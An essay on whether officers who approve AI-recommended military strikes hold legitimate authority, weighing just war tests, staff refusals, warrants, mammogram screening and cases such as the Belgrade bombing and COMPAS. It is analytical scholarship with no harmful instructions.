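Before the attack in Belgrade, an intelligence officer doubted that the building housed the arms agency and telephoned colleagues to say so, but the bombing went ahead. CIA Director George Tenet later testified to Congress about the error. In 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined six others.

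A commander can question a staff officer, and some designers want commanders to be able to question software too. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, proposes a system that would give each recommendation a justification the commander can trace to its sources, and would require human approval before a recommendation could affect weapons. Such a system would have helped the major check the pump repairer's three visits to launch fields. It might not have revealed his other forty visits, because the recommendation did not rely on them. If she had asked a lieutenant what else the man did all day, the lieutenant would at least have known that he had not checked. Designers could reduce this difference by programming the system to search for innocent explanations.

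Staff officers also have a duty to obey the law, since Article 57 binds those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, want commanders to answer for AI systems as "digital subordinates", even when the systems are highly autonomous. This would make the commander responsible for the system, but the comparison is inexact because the system, unlike a human subordinate, has no duties of its own and a court cannot punish it alongside the commander.

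Staff officers sometimes refuse to help with a strike. The journalist Ronen Bergman describes a young lieutenant in Israeli signals intelligence who was told in January 2003 to report when people were inside a building in Gaza. He understood that the aim was to kill whoever was there, and he withheld the information. The strike did not happen, and the army removed him from his post. Software can also decline requests, as Claude did at one American agency. But Claude's refusals come from a company's training, which covers a whole class of requests, while the lieutenant objected to one attack.

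A log may be more reliable than the testimony of an officer who wants to keep his job. But a witness can report a remark that nobody wrote down and explain what people in the room took for granted.

Real staffs often fall short of this standard. The lieutenant was unusual, and an analyst who spends 20 seconds on each name adds little to the program that supplied it. Size is part of a staff's strength, because one person's objection may be enough to stop a mistake. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* calls the old staff model too slow and recommends smaller staffs that use AI. An American corps has already used 20 people to do targeting work that once took 2,000. The argument from continuity is a defense of commanders who relied on a large human staff, so it weakens as armies replace that staff.

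### The traditional tests, one at a time

Four of the five traditional tests give nearly every approver the same result, so they cannot separate a careful approval from a careless one.

| Test | What a ruler must do | What an approver would have to do | Result for approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme rank | Have no superior who could settle the dispute | Have no superior who could decide on the strike | Nearly all fail |
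| Public purpose | Fight for the common good | Approve for the army's purposes, not her own | Nearly all pass |
| Open declaration | Announce the war | Announce the strike | Nearly all fail |
| Representation | Act in the name of a community | Act in the name of the state | Nearly all pass |
| Valid delegation | Nothing, since a sovereign has no superior to delegate power | Hold a power to approve that covers this strike | Varies |

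Taken literally, the test of **supreme rank** would require a president or prime minister to approve every strike, and the cruise missile strike that Obama approved at al-Majalah shows that higher rank does not bring better information. Aquinas's reason for the test, that a private person can appeal to a higher court, is more useful. The major benefits from having a superior because she can refer doubtful cases to him, unless she has only seconds to decide. The test keeps its original meaning only when a strike would start a new conflict.

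The **public purpose** test occasionally rules out a strike that the rules of conduct allow. Suppose the man at the farmhouse really belongs to a rocket crew, and the major approves his death because he owes her brother money. The target is military and nobody else is hurt, so the strike satisfies discrimination and proportionality. But she has used the army for a private quarrel, which medieval writers wanted to prevent. Few approvers have such motives. The major who approved the strike on the pump repairer meant to protect a town, so she passes the public purpose test.

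An **open declaration** of each strike would usually let the target escape. The law sometimes requires a warning to civilians, but it does not entitle fighters to one. Cicero's formal demand also gave the other side a chance to make amends before the fighting began. People on a target list get no such chance, whether a human or an AI system compiled it. Some philosophers doubt that even declarations of war matter morally. Parry quotes Jonathan Glover's view that declarations, uniforms and solemn speeches "in no way reduce the burden of justification for an act of killing".

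An officer passes the test of **representation** by holding her post, but it is harder to say which community she ought to represent. Benbaji discusses Hezbollah, which fights Israel without claiming to act for the Lebanese people. Because Hezbollah uses Lebanon's territory and sovereignty, many people believe it should fight in Lebanon's name or not at all. An American strike in Somalia raises a similar question, since Somalis bear most of the risk and are supposed to share the benefit.

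Parry shows that the result of a vote can depend on whom we count. In his example, Britain considers a cap on footballers' pay. Fans of the richest clubs would vote against it, but football fans as a whole would vote for it. The general public, which wants the best players in the country, would vote against it. Support for a campaign of strikes might likewise differ between the approver's country, the country under attack and the village near the target. These differences bear on whether the campaign is legitimate, but not on how well the major judged one man.

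**Valid delegation** is the informative test because investigators can compare a strike with the order that gave the officer her authority. They may find that she had no authority or that the strike exceeded it. With this test, they can identify a captain who approved a strike without authority while the major was next door, or an analyst who used the major's login.

The question of legitimate authority also applies to people who never approve anything. Stone and Mittelstadt observe that automation often brings in outside experts who make real policy choices, although nobody has given them the authority of the institution they serve. Their example is COMPAS, software that American courts use to assess defendants. It gave the company Northpointe influence over who stays in jail before trial, which had been the state's decision. They argue that a change in who holds power, or in the kind of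 power, creates a new relationship that needs its own justification.

On that view, both the major and the engineer who set the phone list's threshold at 0.90 need authority. An army could reply that it accepted the software with its settings, just as it accepts a rifle with a certain range. The reply works if an officer entitled to decide whom the army attacks knew about the threshold and approved it. Otherwise, part of the decision about whom to kill was made without authority.

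Even this test would pass the major if she had approved the strike without opening the file.

### Thousands of decisions instead of one

The traditional tests of authority were designed for a single decision, such as a government's decision to go to war, which it may debate for weeks and then review from time to time. They don't account for an error rate, but people who approve targets make thousands of decisions. If officers had judged 99% of the roughly 12,000 targets in the first weeks of the 2026 Iran war correctly, they would still have attacked about 120 by mistake.

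Repetition does not in itself weaken authority. A police officer's thousandth arrest is as valid as the first. Repetition can even make it easier to apply Raz's test of whether subordinates do better by obeying. Unlike a ruler who fights one war, an officer who approves 300 strikes leaves a record from which to judge this, provided that the army finds out which strikes were mistakes.

Parry notes that somebody may have authority over some aspects of war and not others. An officer who reliably recognises tanks on live video might therefore have authority over attacks on tanks, but not over attacks on men identified from phone records. The traditional tests cannot make that distinction because they cover only whether a ruler may wage war.

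### Who decides, and what the decider knows

Rank, representation and delegation all concern who makes the decision, but critics of AI targeting worry mainly about what that person knows. Responsible Statecraft argues that an officer who approves a machine's target verifies nothing and merely ratifies a recommendation. Rulers have also made decisions without knowing the facts. The intelligence about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion was false, which undermined the case for the war but did not change the fact that George W. Bush was the president.

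An army can bring the two concerns together. Stone and Mittelstadt allow that a grant of power can include conditions on its use. A decision that breaks those conditions then falls outside the grant. Suppose the order authorizes the major to approve strikes only on men whom two independent sources identify as fighters. If she approves a strike based on one source, she acts without authority as well as carelessly. The condition has to be clear, however. "Positively identified" would not be enough in American practice, which has no common standard for positive identification.

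A more radical reply is that the law of armed conflict already works largely without a test of legitimate authority. Wrange (2017), in *Does Who Matter?*, finds that international law has no single idea of authority and lets different bodies use force on different grounds. A national liberation movement relies on representing a people with a right to govern itself, while other armed groups rely only on military characteristics, such as a chain of command. The rules on going to war may still require a state in principle. But non-state groups can create an armed conflict, and international law then often doesn't penalize them for continuing to fight. Wrange concludes that, in practice, the rules on conduct in war undermine any requirement of legitimate authority.

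Rebels can still face trial at home, although under a customary rule governments should try to grant the widest possible amnesty after a civil war. On this view of the law, the rules of conduct might apply even to the Zepos, the imaginary gang that declared war on the state, if they were organised enough and the fighting were intense enough.

If the law can regulate rebels whether or not they had a right to fight, it can also regulate people who approve targets whether or not they had the authority to do so. Article 57 already does this, because it binds the captain as well as the major. This suits the people under attack, who need protection from both authorized and unauthorized attackers.

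But Wrange's finding concerns a group's right to fight. How the group is organised matters more in law. Additional Protocol I defines armed forces as organised forces under a command that is responsible for its subordinates' conduct, and Additional Protocol II, on civil wars, also refers to "responsible command". A crowd whose members each attacked whomever they liked would not qualify. The law has therefore weakened the test for rulers but kept something close to the test of delegation, which is the useful one for approvers.

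### Who writes the list of options

Suppose the major's screen offers three choices: strike now, strike after dark, or leave the man alone. She would prefer to watch him for another hour, but that isn't one of the choices, so she chooses the strike after dark. She decided freely, but whoever designed the menu had already ruled out the best option.

The same thing can happen with whole plans. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that saves staff time and mental effort by generating several courses of action for a commander to consider. Military Strategy Magazine reports speculation that commanders may end up as the agents of advanced AI systems, reversing the usual relationship.

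Rulers have long chosen from lists their advisers drew up, and a person who can reject every option still decides. In October 1962, President John F. Kennedy's senior generals urged him to bomb Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He chose a naval blockade instead, which his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had suggested. Kennedy had a real choice because his advisers disagreed and he had several days to hear them. An officer who gets all her options from one program in a few minutes has neither advantage. An army could restore some of the disagreement by having a staff officer propose an option before seeing the program's list.

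Rejecting an option also matters less when the next one comes from the same list, as in the farmhouse case. The major controls which entries the army attacks, but not what kind of person appears on the list. The officers who set the campaign's objectives and the people who configured the software decided that, so an investigator should ask about their authority too.

### Approval in advance for a whole class

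Commanders sometimes approve a type of target before anyone has found an example, usually to save time. During the 1991 Gulf War, according to Global Security Review, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and moved before American forces could strike them. If a commander has already approved attacks on launchers, the crews have less time to escape.

This closely resembles what a sovereign does, though it looks unlike a decision about a particular man. A ruler who goes to war approves attacks on a whole class of people, the enemy's fighters, and leaves the choice of individuals to others. Armies extend the idea through "mission command", in which a commander states the aim and lets subordinates work out how to achieve it. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) applies this to machines. In its scenario, the commander sets the limits on risk and the events the machine must report,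 and an unmanned ground vehicle carries out the task locally, which saves a soldier's life. The commander keeps command of the mission but gives up some moment-to-moment control.

How well this works depends on whether the machine can check the limits it is given. A sensor can check a limit like "Stop and report if anyone comes within 50 metres", but "Attack only members of rocket crews" leaves the machine to determine who belongs to a rocket crew, which is the question the commander needed somebody to answer.

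Traditional wars partly avoided this difficulty because uniforms showed who belonged to the approved class, and a soldier on the spot could see whether a man was surrendering. Armed groups often wear no uniform, so armies look for substitutes in data. Phillips, citing Glenn Voelz, a writer on the changing character of war, reports that American forces collected biometric data on more than 1.1 million people in Afghanistan between 2004 and 2011, equivalent to about one in six men of fighting age. Fingerprints can identify a man, but somebody still has to judge whether he fights. When software is used to classify people, a commander who approves a class of targets in advance also accepts the software's mistakes about who belongs to it.

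### Public wars and secret approvals

Rulers stopped formally declaring war long before armies used AI. The United States last declared war in June 1942, against Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, and has since fought in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq without a declaration. Newspapers still reported these wars, voters argued about them, and the enemy knew who was attacking. Other kinds of publicity can serve the purposes of a declaration, so the lack of a formal one matters less than it seems.

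Approvals differ because fighting does not reveal them. After an explosion in a village, the people there know that somebody attacked, and often which country did. They can't tell from the explosion who approved the strike, whether software proposed the target or how long anyone looked at the file. Secrecy before an attack is an ordinary part of war, as even Aquinas accepted, but it is harder to justify afterwards. It hides the facts outsiders would need to judge whether the officer acted within a valid delegation, which is the one informative test.

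### A judge signing a warrant

Rulers are poor models for approvers, but other officials may be better ones. Benbaji explains authority through the examples of courts and police officers: only courts may decide legal cases, and usually only police officers may arrest suspects. Phillips quotes Voelz's remark that targeting files now have "more in common with police arrest warrants than with conventional targeting". In older wars, a man was a target because he belonged to an army, but in campaigns against armed groups he is often a target because of his own actions. Officers therefore make what the legal scholars Samuel Issacharoff and Richard Pildes call "quasi-adjudicative judgments" about individuals.

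The procedures are alike too. A police officer gathers evidence and proposes an arrest, and a judge who took no part in the investigation decides whether the evidence is sufficient. American law recognises that someone who holds the right office can still fail to do its job. In *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971), the Supreme Court rejected a search warrant that the state's attorney general had issued while he was leading the investigation. In *Lo-Ji Sales v. New York* (1979), a town judge signed an incomplete warrant, joined the police in searching a bookshop and decided during the search what they could take. The court held that he had stopped acting as a judge. The constitution also forbids general warrants, which do not specify what the police may search or seize, and approving every phone above a certain score looks much like issuing one.

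In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider a score from the COMPAS software in sentencing. It ruled that the score must not determine whether a person goes to prison, and that the report containing it must warn of its limitations. An army could adopt both rules for target lists.

A judge who issues a warrant is independent of the police, while an approver belongs to the organisation that wants the strike and may answer for the campaign's success. A warrant also usually leads to a hearing at which the suspect can contest the evidence, and a wrongly arrested man can go home, but someone killed by a mistaken strike can do neither. Warrants suit planned strikes better than emergencies, though the same is true of police work, since officers need no warrant to stop a murder in progress.

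A judge's signature doesn't guarantee scrutiny either. According to government reports, the American court that approves surveillance in intelligence cases rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012. Government lawyers may have withdrawn weak applications or changed them at the court's request, so the low number of rejections doesn't prove that the judges approved everything automatically. But it does show that a legal procedure can exist for decades without outsiders being able to tell how much checking it involves.

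### A doctor relying on a test

Doctors also resemble approvers because they act on results they did not produce and may not be able to explain. A doctor does not need to know how a laboratory machine works if trials have shown how often it is wrong. The same could be true of a major who approves targets proposed by a program, which weakens the objection that nobody may act on the output of an opaque system.

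Medicine also shows how to use a test that produces many false alarms. Most women flagged by a screening mammogram do not have breast cancer, so doctors take further images, and often a tissue sample, before they consider surgery. The invented phone list, on which about one name in four belonged to a rocket crew, is a similar screening result. It justifies looking more closely at the 136 people on it, but not attacking them all.

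Good tests depend on learning from results. A biopsy usually shows whether a scan was right, and doctors can use that result to judge the next scan. After a strike, analysts may never find out who the dead man was, and they may count him as a fighter because the software had classified him as one. Unlike tumours, enemies also change their behaviour to avoid being identified. A fighter who learns that the software looks for frequent changes of phone can keep the same phone.

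The deepest difference is that a doctor acts for the patient, who can refuse treatment, while a target does not benefit from the strike and cannot refuse it. Quarantine is a closer medical parallel, because a health official may confine someone who tests positive, even without his consent, to protect other people. Her power comes from public law rather than her skill with tests, so an equally skilled private doctor could not confine him. But unlike a strike, a mistaken quarantine can be ended after a second test.
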